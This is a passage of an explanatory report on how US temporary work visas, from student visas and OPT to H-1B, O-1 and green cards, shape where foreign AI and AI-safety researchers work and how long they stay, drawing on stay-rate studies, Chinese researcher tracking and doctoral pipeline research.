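# How temporary work visas affect where frontier AI and safety researchers work, and how long they stay

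## How temporary work visas work, and who at AI companies holds them

A temporary work visa lets a foreign national work in a country until a fixed date, usually for a named employer. These visas matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because its researchers come from all over the world, while a small number of companies in a few countries do most of the advanced work. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They employ people who build the models and safety staff, who test models for dangerous behaviour or research ways to prevent it. Nonprofits and governments also employ safety staff. For anyone in these jobs who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, visa terms can affect which country they choose, which employers can hire them and how long they stay.

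Most frontier labs are headquartered in the United States, where a foreign researcher usually goes through several immigration statuses, each with its own rules, before settling permanently.

### From student visa to green card

Ketan Khare, a chemical engineer whose story appears in the American policy magazine City Journal, took sixteen years to get from a student visa to permanent residence. He does not work in AI, but AI researchers use the same visas, and he held them in a common order.

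In 2007 he left India for a doctorate at Texas Tech University on an F-1 student visa. Students apply for this visa after a university offers them a place. The law sets no annual limit on F-1 visas and no fixed end date for the stay. Students may remain for the "duration of status", meaning as long as they keep to their programme and its conditions. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs most of the immigration system, issued a rule that would have limited many stays to four years, less than most doctorates take. A federal court in Massachusetts vacated the rule on 16 November, before it took effect, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* (2026).

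After finishing his doctorate in 2013, Khare moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute under Optional Practical Training (OPT). OPT is an extension of the student visa that lets foreign graduates of US universities work for one year, or three in science and engineering. Graduates apply on their university's recommendation, and there is no quota. Losing a job does not end OPT immediately, but graduates can spend at most 150 days without work over the full three years, according to guidance for students at UMass Lowell. In the two extra years, the job must also relate to the degree and take up at least 20 hours a week, and each employer must complete a training plan. In October 2026, DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 for a first OPT period and $30,000 for each later one, but the present rules hold unless a final rule replaces them (National Law Review, *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees*,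 2026).

In 2015 Khare moved to an H-1B, the main US temporary visa for graduate-level jobs, for a fellowship at Georgetown University. The employer applies for the visa, which lasts up to three years, and can renew it once, for a total of six. Changing jobs does not restart the six years. According to Dartmouth's *About H-1B Visas*, only a full year outside the United States does. Congress caps new H-1B workers at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 with advanced US degrees. Companies request far more places than that, so the government holds a draw, which now favours higher-paid applicants. It has also tried to add six-figure fees, which are still in dispute. Universities and certain nonprofit or government research bodies are cap-exempt, meaning they can hire on H-1Bs at any time without entering the draw, so Georgetown could sponsor Khare directly.

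An H-1B worker whose job ends has a grace period of up to 60 days or until the visa's end date, whichever comes first. During that time, another employer can file a petition, and the worker can generally start the new job once the government receives it, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Without a new petition or another basis for staying, the worker has to leave. On 11 September 2026, DHS proposed abolishing the grace period, so that a worker would fall out of status the day after the job ended. The public had until 10 November to comment, and the grace period remains in force until DHS publishes a final rule, according to the National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants* (2026).

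A more eminent researcher might have skipped the H-1B for the O-1, a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability". Scientists must legally be among the small percentage who have reached the very top of their field, according to Louisiana State University's guide *O-1 Visa Status*. The O-1 has no annual cap, but it requires a sponsor. It lasts up to three years at first and can then be extended by one year at a time, with no fixed maximum. If the job ends, O-1 holders get the same 60 days as H-1B workers, but the time is less useful to them. They may work only in the position described in the approved petition and must wait for approval before starting a new job, according to Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status*. An H-1B worker can start once the government receives the new employer's petition. Even so, O-1 approvals across all fields rose from 8,838 in 2020 to 19,457 in 2024, according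 to *How does the United States define "extraordinary talent"?* (Häzaq, 2026).

Permanent residence, or a green card, ends a worker's dependence on an employer and the time limit on their stay. Most applicants need an employer to sponsor them, and most employers must first pass a labour-market test known as PERM. Khare aimed for EB-1, a category in which people of extraordinary ability can sponsor themselves. Employers can extend an H-1B beyond six years once a green card application is far enough along; University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Maintaining H-1B Compliance* gives one threshold as 365 days since the first filing. Khare evidently had no application that far along when his six years ended in 2021, and he had to go back to India. He filed his petition, spent nearly a year in Mumbai waiting for the US consulate to deal with it, and returned to the US as a permanent resident in October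 2023.

Khare's route to a green card depended partly on where he was born. The government issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and no more than 7 per cent may go to people born in any one country. Khare is Indian but was born in Kuwait, so he joined a short queue while Indians who had filed before him kept waiting. Self-sponsorship has since become harder. Approval rates for the extraordinary-ability category fell from 75 per cent near the end of the Biden administration to 32 per cent by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania's path to US citizenship sees 'huge decline'* (2026).

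### Quota, employer tie and expiry date

Khare's history shows that "visa problems" can come from separate restrictions. A quota limits how many people can get a permission in a year. An employer tie makes the right to stay depend on a job with the sponsoring employer. An expiry date ends the permission even if the job is going well. Khare had to leave only because his permission expired. Nothing in his story suggests that Georgetown wanted him gone, and he never faced the H-1B quota because a university employed him.

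The table shows the restrictions on each permission. It includes two other visas that AI employers use. The L-1 lets a multinational company move someone to its US offices if they have worked for it abroad for at least a year. The J-1 is an exchange visa that many visiting scholars use.

| Permission | Annual quota | Employer tie | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa | None | None (tied to the university) | No fixed date; lasts as long as the programme |
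| OPT | None | Loose: the graduate can change jobs, within a limit on days without work | 1 year, or 3 in science and engineering |
| H-1B | 65,000 plus 20,000; universities and some research bodies exempt | Yes | 3 years, renewable to 6; longer if a green card is pending |
| O-1 | None | Yes | Up to 3 years, then yearly extensions without limit |
| L-1 | None | Yes, to the multinational | 5 years for specialists, 7 for managers |
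| J-1 (professors and research scholars) | None | Yes, to the sponsoring programme | Up to 5 years, not renewable |
| Green card | About 140,000 through employment, with a 7 per cent limit per country | None once granted | None |

Citizens of some countries also have options outside the ordinary H-1B lottery, such as the TN visa for Canadians and Mexicans and the E-3 for Australians. A Canadian and an Indian with the same job offer can therefore have quite different odds of getting a work visa.

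A remedy for one restriction may do nothing for the others. Doubling the H-1B quota would not have kept Khare in the country, and it would not help an O-1 holder after a layoff. A longer grace period would not help a graduate whose employer loses the draw. The restrictions also make each other worse. Someone who holds an H-1B through a university has never counted against the cap, so moving to a company means entering the draw for the first time. In practice, this ties them to their employer more tightly than the visa's terms suggest, because most private-sector jobs are subject to the quota.

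OPT softens the effect of the H-1B quota. Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that three years of OPT let a science graduate enter the H-1B lottery up to three times while already working. In late 2018 the chipmaker Intel was relying on OPT to keep more than a thousand employees who had lost that year's lottery. They were doing the same jobs as colleagues who had won, but their permission to work would run out sooner.

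### Three meanings of "retention"

Arguments about whether a country or a company "retains" its researchers get confused because the word can mean that a researcher stays in the country, stays with the employer, or remains able to do the same work. The same visa rule can make one of these outcomes more likely and another less likely.

Tying a visa to an employer makes it harder to leave a job, since the worker must find another employer willing to sponsor them, so it tends to keep people at their companies. Arnold and colleagues concluded that US immigration law "favors large companies and restricts labor mobility", to the detriment of startups and the workers themselves. But if the employer ends the job, the worker has only 60 days to find a new sponsor, so the same tie can lead people to leave the country after layoffs.

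OPT is nearly the opposite. Graduates can change employers without the new employer having to take over a visa, which helps the country keep them but makes it harder for any one employer to do so. In science and engineering, though, the job has to match the degree. A physicist who wants to move into AI safety has to show that the new work relates to physics or change status first.

The ability to keep doing the same work is the hardest of these outcomes to see in official data, because a person can lose it without moving or changing employers. An O-1 covers only the position in the petition, so a researcher whose role changes enough may need a new petition. Other limits apply regardless of visa category. Security clearances generally require US citizenship, so a safety researcher with a green card or an H-1B can lose access to their team's testing if it becomes classified.

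The usual measure of retention is the stay rate, the share of a group still in the country a given number of years after graduating. Five years after his doctorate, Khare was in Washington and would have counted as having stayed. After nine years he was in Mumbai and would have counted as having left, but after eleven he was back in the US. Georgetown did not get him back, and by 2025 he was working at the University of Arkansas. The stay rate also doesn't measure the "lost productivity and a complete inability to plan" that he described for his time in Mumbai.

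One AI case raises the same difficulty, although Häzaq reports it only in outline. A Meta researcher who had lived in the United States for seven years visited family in China, was refused re-entry at San Francisco, and moved to London. The United States lost him, but Meta may not have, since it has a large office in Britain and he could have kept working for the company from there. Even then, his American team would have had to work with him across eight time zones.

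### What the figures on AI companies' staff cover

Much of the published evidence on foreigners in American AI covers where people were born or educated, not their visa status. A researcher born in Shanghai may be a US citizen, a green card holder, an O-1 holder or a recent graduate on OPT, and only the last two can lose the right to stay because a job ends or a date passes.

The best-known figure also counts foreign-born staff rather than visa holders. In the summer of 2025 Meta assembled a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, partly by hiring from Google and OpenAI, and an employee leaked its internal roster. By City Journal's count, 33 of the unit's 44 members were foreign-born, 21 of them Chinese, and 28 of the 36 people who had joined that year were immigrants. City Journal contrasts the 33 with "just 11 Americans", but some of the 33 may be naturalised citizens, who are also American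 and need no visa. The roster is good evidence that Meta recruited this unit largely from people who grew up elsewhere, but it shows only that at most 33 members could have been on temporary visas.

Other counts also fail to separate visa holders from other immigrants. An analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on the 2025 *Forbes* list of leading AI startups, as reported in Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*. Those founders include Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa and has been a US citizen since 2002. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites an estimate that about 72 per cent of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States. That measure leaves out foreigners who came to the United States for their first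 degree, and it includes people who have long since become citizens. Kraus also cites a 2021 survey that asked about visas directly, in which 69 per cent of US-based AI researchers said that the visa and immigration problems of foreign researchers and students were a serious obstacle to high-quality research. The survey measures how many researchers saw a problem, including those who saw it only among their colleagues, but not how many held visas.

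Visa figures are available for one frontier lab, Anthropic, which had 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries in fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to government data cited by Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Some of these people will have left and others will have got green cards, so 219 is not the number of current employees on H-1Bs. The same government database also mixes first approvals with renewals. *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that only 2,088 of the 4,205 approvals for the Indian technology company Infosys in fiscal 2026 were for new employment. If the Anthropic figure also combines the two, someone sponsored in 2022 and again in 2025 could be counted twice. The figure also leaves out everyone at Anthropic on an O-1, an L-1 or OPT.

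Anthropic's use of the H-1B seems to be growing fast. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B* relays Business Insider's analysis of Labor Department data, which compared the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, while Google's fell by 64 per cent. Employers obtain certification before they petition for a visa, so these numbers are a better measure of hiring plans than of arrivals. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that immigration restrictions could hurt recruitment and retention, and separately that its public positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

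In 2019, Arnold and colleagues provisionally estimated how many people with significant AI skills entered each route per year, across all US employers. OPT had the most, at ten to fifteen thousand, followed by the H-1B with several thousand, the J-1 and employment-based green cards with a few thousand each, the L-1 with about a thousand and the O-1 with a few hundred. The same person can be counted under several routes in different years, and the estimates predate the boom in large language models. A frontier lab that recruits from the top of the field probably relies on the O-1 more than the average AI employer does. If so, H-1B counts understate such a lab's dependence on temporary visas by more than they would for a bank or a carmaker.

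None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. The H-1B covers most kinds of graduate-level jobs, so Anthropic's 219 approvals may include people who test models for dangerous behaviour, data-centre designers and accountants, in unknown proportions. The Meta roster covers a unit whose purpose is to build more capable models. Company figures also leave out safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. Some of them work for cap-exempt employers, where the quota, the tie to an employer and the visa's expiry date pose different risks than they do at an AI company.

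## Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States: who stayed and who left

Company figures seldom show who holds a visa, but researchers publish under their own names, so anyone can list the foreign researchers at a conference and look them up years later. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did this for researchers from China in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* China was the obvious country to pick because 27 per cent of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in their 2019 data had taken their first degree there, compared with 11 per cent each for India and Europe. Chinese researchers have also faced visa delays and suspicion since 2018, so if the United States were driving researchers away, the effect should be visible among them.

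### A hundred researchers, six years later

The names came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a 2020 Paulson Institute study that Sheehan co-wrote. It sampled 675 people with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the top AI conference, which accepts about a fifth of submissions. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were doing research at a US institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. The US institutions therefore lost an average of a little over 2 per cent of the group a year over six years.

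By 2025, many of the 87 had moved from universities to companies. That year, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors at US universities, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company researchers were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Visas are a fairly small obstacle for universities, which are exempt from the H-1B cap, and for the technology giants, which have the money and lawyers to try several visa routes. Researchers at small startups or nonprofits might have fared worse, but the study does not report on them separately.

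Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China in 2023 to start Moonshot AI. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download and adapt, and many American startups now build on them. Yang is only one departure in a hundred in the stay rate, which does not reflect how much his return affected competition between the two countries. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute any of the ten departures to a visa problem.

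If these 100 people were a random draw from all such researchers, the true share of stayers would probably lie between 79 and 92 per cent.

A more serious limit for this report is that the study did not record visa status, so an unknown number of the 87 may be citizens or permanent residents. The study also sorts people by employer, so a researcher who moved to an American company's London office might still count among the 87. It leaves out Chinese people who came to the United States as undergraduates. It also leaves out anyone who failed to get a visa or never applied for one, because it starts with people already in the country.

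### Stay rates among earlier graduates

Official stay rates are more informative about visa status because they start with people who held temporary visas when they graduated. *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025), from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), reports that 13,150 (83 per cent) of the 15,800 Chinese graduates who earned US doctorates between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) puts the share at 85 per cent for the classes of 2012 to 2014, roughly ten years after graduation. Both figures cover all of science and engineering, including the social sciences.

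The figures specific to AI are older. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced the careers of about 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities. Around 90 per cent of the foreign graduates took a US job after graduating, and more than 80 per cent stayed in the country for at least five years. The stay rate among Chinese graduates was above 90 per cent. The share who stayed immediately after graduating was about the same for the class of 2018 as for the class of 2014, according to Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, in which the researchers describe their data.

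In a separate study of science and technology as a whole, CSET found that about 90 per cent of the Chinese nationals who completed US doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in February 2017. The group numbered about 55,000, according to Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022).

| Source | Chinese researchers covered | When checked | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
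| CSET | Science and technology doctorates, 2000–2015 | February 2017 | About 90% |
| CSET | AI doctorates, including the classes of 2014 and 2018 | Up to five years after graduation | Over 90% |
| NCSES | Science and engineering doctorates, 2012–14 | February 2023 | 85% |
| NCSES | Science and engineering doctorates, 2017–19 | February 2023 | 83% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | NeurIPS 2019 authors at US institutions | 2025 | 87% |

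The share of graduates who stay may have declined modestly. The 2017–19 graduates had about five fewer years to leave than the 2012–14 graduates, yet a slightly larger share had left. But the gap is only two percentage points, and the older CSET figure probably excludes the social sciences, whose foreign graduates go home far more often. The Carnegie result should also be a little higher than the others, because people already settled in American research jobs are less likely to leave than new graduates.

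Graduates' plans also show no sign of an exodus. Among temporary visa holders of all nationalities, the share of new doctorate recipients who intended to stay in the United States rose from 72.0 per cent in 2018 to 75.8 per cent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* (2025). None of these figures extends past 2025, so they can show little about the effects of the latest visa fees and proposed rules.

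### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that researchers were gaining skills at American universities and then taking them to China. It covers the 223 people who wrote the first five research papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, to trace where each person had worked or studied, and found affiliations for 201 of them. More than half of those, 111 people, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at a US institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of those nine were still affiliated with a US institution.

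In June 2026 the pair extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors and found much the same result. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution (2026), the Stanford think tank that published both versions, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. The number with any US affiliation had risen to 80, and most of them were now in China.

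Both findings can be true because the two teams sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and checked how many left. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, a group that would almost never include a Chinese graduate who stayed in America and joined Google. Likewise, a list of Moonshot's researchers with American degrees would consist almost entirely of people who had returned, even if 87 per cent of their classmates had stayed. The DeepSeek study can show how much a Chinese company relies on people with American experience, but not what share of US-trained researchers leave.

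Even with a high stay rate, many graduates leave and can be hired elsewhere. About 2,700 Chinese graduates from 2017–19, or 17 per cent, had left by 2023. They worked in every field of science, and some went to countries other than China, but the total is still more than thirty times the number of DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation.

Some of the career histories in the DeepSeek study may be wrong. The US institutions that OpenAlex lists for the authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and Zero to Three, which are unlikely affiliations for people who build language models. Some of these entries may belong to other researchers with the same name, since many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) reports a similar case, in which OpenAlex had apparently merged one paper's author with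 a biomedical researcher. A merged record would gain both foreign affiliations and citations, which could exaggerate the number of DeepSeek authors with American experience and help explain why those authors appear to be the most cited. It would not undermine the finding that over half had never left China, because false foreign affiliations would make that group look smaller than it is. Short stays abroad that produced no publication would make it look larger.

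The DeepSeek authors who had never worked or studied abroad may matter more for immigration policy than those who returned to China. A longer visa or a faster green card can help keep researchers who have already come to the United States, but these authors were never in a position to use either.

### Whether fewer are coming

Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that the United States is attracting fewer Chinese researchers, even though it keeps most of those who arrive. They compare the 2019 NeurIPS sample with a second one that the Paulson Institute took in 2022. The share of authors who came from China rose from 29 per cent to nearly half. Chinese institutions' share of the sample rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while US institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

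The 2022 study reports that more Chinese researchers were staying in China but gives no percentage. The other figures allow a rough estimate. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution came from China, about 38 per cent of the Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample worked in China, close to the tracker's 37 per cent. The same calculation for 2022 gives between 55 and 60 per cent.

This large change in where Chinese researchers work does not prove that fewer were leaving. On the same assumption, Chinese researchers working outside China made up about 18 per cent of all authors in 2019 and about 20 per cent in 2022. Most of the growth was in China, while the group abroad kept its share of a growing field. The comparison also spans the pandemic, when the US and Chinese governments restricted travel, and conference authors include many people who moved years before they published.

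The net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. *Research and Development*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes these figures as falls in the number moving to the country, but the full chapter, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), defines the measure as the number of researchers who move in minus the number who move out. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If 1,000 arrive and 970 leave, it is 30, a fall of 90 per cent with no change in arrivals.

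The chapter gives the net flow of researchers into the United States, as a twelve-month rolling average, as 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The headline percentages imply about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so the net gain grew for some years after 2017 before falling sharply. The United States still gained researchers in 2025, while Canada, Germany and India all lost more than they attracted. The published figures do not show whether the fall came from fewer arrivals, more departures or both.

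The 89 per cent fall also cannot confirm that fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States, because the chart does not include China. Zeki, the company behind the figure, identifies AI talent outside China from papers, models and other public work. The fall is better evidence that the United States has become somewhat less attractive to researchers from other countries.

### China's K visa

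China has been trying to attract those researchers. China Daily's *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent* (2025) reports that the premier signed a decree in August 2025 creating the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, effective 1 October. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025), but not a job offer. China's ordinary work visa, the Z, requires an employer to sponsor the applicant first.

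ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) contrasts China's K visa with the $100,000 fee the United States announced for H-1B sponsors at about the same time. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that the two changes together could encourage foreigners with American doctorates to leave for China or elsewhere.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people have received a K visa, and the application process is unclear. eChinacities, a website for foreigners in China, reported in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* that embassies had yet to publish detailed procedures. Travel of China's guide *China K Visa* describes document checklists on embassy websites. Neither is dated, so the two may differ only because the guide was written later.

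The K visa cannot have played a part in most of the returns described above, because Chinese citizens need no visa to go home. It could matter to Chinese-born researchers who have become US citizens, since China does not recognise dual nationality, and to young scientists from countries such as India or Pakistan.

### How much visas explain

The best direct evidence on researchers' motives comes from a survey in autumn 2019. For *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Kraus's 69 per cent figure on visa problems as an obstacle to research comes from the same survey. Asked what would matter in their own decision to move abroad, 47 per cent of respondents chose ease of immigration to the new country, fewer than chose professional opportunities (91 per cent), lifestyle and culture (79 per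 cent), the political climate (66 per cent) or personal relations (60 per cent).

Of all respondents, 24 per cent named immigration difficulties in the country where they already lived, but that average includes citizens, who do not face them. Among US residents with a first degree from another country, the figure was 40 per cent. Respondents could choose any number of factors, so the survey shows how many people cared about each one but not how much they cared. It also did not list pay separately, so the results cannot separate the attraction of American salaries from that of American laboratories.

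Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite a CSET survey of AI doctoral graduates from US universities, including some who had left the country. Of those who left, 58 per cent said job opportunities were highly relevant to their decision, 57 per cent said family and friends were, and 33 per cent said the US immigration system was. Perhaps few of that last group left because of the immigration system alone. In the same research, 60 per cent of the non-citizens reported significant problems with the system. More than 80 per cent of foreign AI graduates were staying for at least five years, so many evidently stayed despite such problems.

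Differences between nationalities also suggest that visa trouble is not the main reason for leaving. Among the 2017–19 doctoral graduates, NCSES found that 97 per cent of Iranians and 86 per cent of Indians were still in the United States in 2023, but only 50 per cent of South Koreans. If visa trouble were the main reason, South Koreans should have stayed at the highest rate of the three, because Iranians have faced repeated US travel bans and Indians have the longest green card queues. But South Koreans have an attractive country to return to. A difficult visa can even keep people in the country, because someone who doubts they could get back in has a reason not to leave.

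China has also become more attractive to return to. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago it offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI, but researchers can now do so there in their own language. So more people might go home even if American visa rules had never changed.

The effect of suspicion is harder to separate from that of visas, because Chinese researchers have often faced both at once. Prosecutors indicted several Chinese scientists in the United States in cases that often collapsed, and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had seized and searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. A green card ends visa trouble, but its holders can still face suspicion. If suspicion were the main cause of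 departures, permanent residents and citizens would therefore be leaving too, whereas visa problems would mostly drive out people on temporary visas. None of these studies records immigration status at the time of departure, so they cannot be used to compare these groups.

Visas may have more influence on which American employer a researcher joins. CSET found that among AI doctoral graduates who went into the private sector, more than 40 per cent of the Americans worked at small companies, compared with less than 20 per cent of the foreigners. CSET attributes the gap to immigration obstacles, since sponsoring a worker is often too slow and costly for a startup. Some foreign graduates may also prefer large companies for other reasons.

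## From doctoral student to AI company: the student visa route

A foreign researcher who applies to an American company from abroad needs an employer willing to sponsor someone it has never seen at work, usually through an H-1B lottery it may well lose. A doctorate avoids both problems at first. The student visa has no quota, so a university place is enough to get in. During the degree, companies can hire the student as an intern under Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which permits work that forms part of the course. A university official approves it, and the student needs no separate government work permit. After graduation, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets the student work for up to three years while the employer seeks a longer visa.

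In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) used government records to estimate how many people get through each stage. Among foreign students who completed US doctorates in any field, 67 per cent obtained OPT, and 41 per cent of those then moved to an H-1B. Another 11 per cent of all these graduates went straight to an H-1B. In total, about 39 per cent reached an H-1B, or slightly more counting people who collected the visa at a consulate abroad.

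The J-1 exchange visa is a larger entry route for people with doctorates than the student visa. Clemens and colleagues estimate that 29,000 people with doctorates arrive on a J-1 each year, while 23,000 foreign students finish US doctorates and 9,000 people with doctorates come from abroad on an H-1B. But J-1 rules have historically prevented most participants from settling, so the student route matters more for long careers in the United States.

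### Adviser, internship, first job

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025, revised March 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, is the most detailed study of this route in AI. It uses CSET's career histories of 1,757 people who wrote AI-related dissertations at twenty leading US universities and graduated between 2014 and 2018. It combines these with publication records, details of 1,408 advisers, surveys of students and advisers, and interviews with five people.

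The study had no data on visas or birthplace, so it counted anyone with a first degree from outside the United States as an immigrant. Just over half of the sample were immigrants by this definition. The study split them into 522 people from low- and middle-income Asian countries, 96 per cent of them from India or China, and 396 from everywhere else.

| | First degree in the US | Mainly India and China | Other countries |
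|---|---|---|---|
| Had an adviser with a foreign first degree | 33% | 53% | 53% |
| Did an industry internship during the doctorate | 27% | 55% | 43% |
| Took a first job in industry | 51% | 70% | 58% |
| Took a first job at a top AI employer | 26% | 51% | 38% |

Fry and Glennon divide the route into three stages, starting with the match between student and adviser. Admissions committees can struggle to interpret grades and references from unfamiliar universities, but a professor who studied in the applicant's country can interpret them easily. Among students in the same year, department and university, with similar publications and work experience, immigrants were about 14 percentage points more likely than Americans to have an immigrant adviser. In the survey, 60 per cent of immigrants had known their adviser before starting, compared with 45 per cent of Americans. One student had met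 their adviser when the professor visited the student's home city on business.

Internships are the second stage. After similar adjustments, the mainly Indian and Chinese group was 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to do an industry internship and 14 points more likely to do one at a top AI employer. In this group, 27 per cent said their adviser had directly arranged an internship, compared with 5 per cent of Americans. An adviser's links to companies mattered most outside the top ten universities and outside computer science departments. The leading computer science departments have formal recruiting arrangements with companies, so students there depend less on their adviser's contacts.

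At the third stage, the first job, the Indian and Chinese group was 12 to 16 percentage points more likely than Americans to go into industry, depending on the adjustments, and 8 to 18 points more likely to join a top AI employer. Fry and Glennon suggest that internships may be more necessary for this group because they let companies that cannot judge a foreign degree assess the candidate's work directly. They note that 61 per cent of the group's members at top AI employers had done an internship, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else there.

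That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Indian and Chinese students did more internships. Combining the percentages gives a rough estimate that 57 per cent of Indian and Chinese students who had interned joined a top employer, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not. For other students, the figures are about 46 and 22 per cent. An internship was therefore associated with a larger advantage for the other students, and the figures do not show that Indian and Chinese students needed internships more than others did.

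Fry and Glennon state that none of their findings are causal. Students who want to work in industry are likely to look for well-connected advisers and apply for internships, and they might have joined the same companies without either. Fry and Glennon adjust for publications and earlier jobs but not for ambition, and the Indian and Chinese students reported stronger industry goals before they started. The survey evidence is also limited, since only 14 per cent of the students contacted and 10 per cent of the advisers replied.

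The sample includes only people who finished a US doctorate, so it cannot show how many researchers reach the same companies by other routes. "Top AI employer" is also a loose category. It covers 22 companies that were highly valued or highly rated in about 2018, including Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google, Facebook and Nvidia. It leaves out OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

### How visas affect the first job

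Some of the students' choices did reflect visa rules. One student told Fry and Glennon that a postdoctoral position was much riskier for a foreigner, because "if you use up your OPT, you're then screwed". An adviser said that several foreign students had gone to large firms that could handle their visas.

Universities are exempt from the H-1B cap, but a postdoc who later moves to a company has to enter the H-1B lottery then, perhaps with no OPT left if they aren't selected. The cap therefore makes it riskier to try academic research first and decide about industry later.

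The same quota can make universities more attractive to graduates who cannot get a company visa. In *Settling for Academia?* (2019), the economists Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado studied the period after 2004, when the H-1B cap began to limit hiring. They used citizens of five countries, including Canada and Australia, as a comparison group because those citizens could get other work visas. The cap made other foreign graduates more likely to work at universities, even outside their field of study. This is better evidence of cause than Fry and Glennon's comparison, but it covers graduates in general rather than AI researchers.

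The two results are compatible, because foreign AI graduates may go into industry more often than Americans but less often than they would without a quota. AI companies pay far more than universities and have more computing power, so the quota probably pushes fewer people into academia in AI than in most other fields.

CSET found that few foreign AI graduates join small companies. Lack of interest is probably not the reason. In *Why Foreign STEM PhDs Are Unlikely to Work for US Technology Startups* (2019), Michael Roach and John Skrentny found that foreign science and engineering graduates applied to startups and received offers about as often as Americans, but were only about half as likely to work at one. A graduate with offers from a startup and from Google has good reason to consider which company is more likely to still be in business, and to have an immigration lawyer, when OPT runs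 out.

### Internships after the August guidance

The government tried to restrict three parts of this route in 2026. The first change to reach students concerned internships. Since 1991, universities had generally been able to approve curricular practical training (CPT) for an internship that earned course credit, even if the degree did not require one. In August the Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), the federal office that certifies universities to enrol foreign students, sent them two messages with a narrower interpretation. According to SEVP's *Guidance for Designated School Officials regarding Curricular Practical Training* (2026), universities may approve CPT only if every student on the degree programme, American or foreign, has to do practical training.

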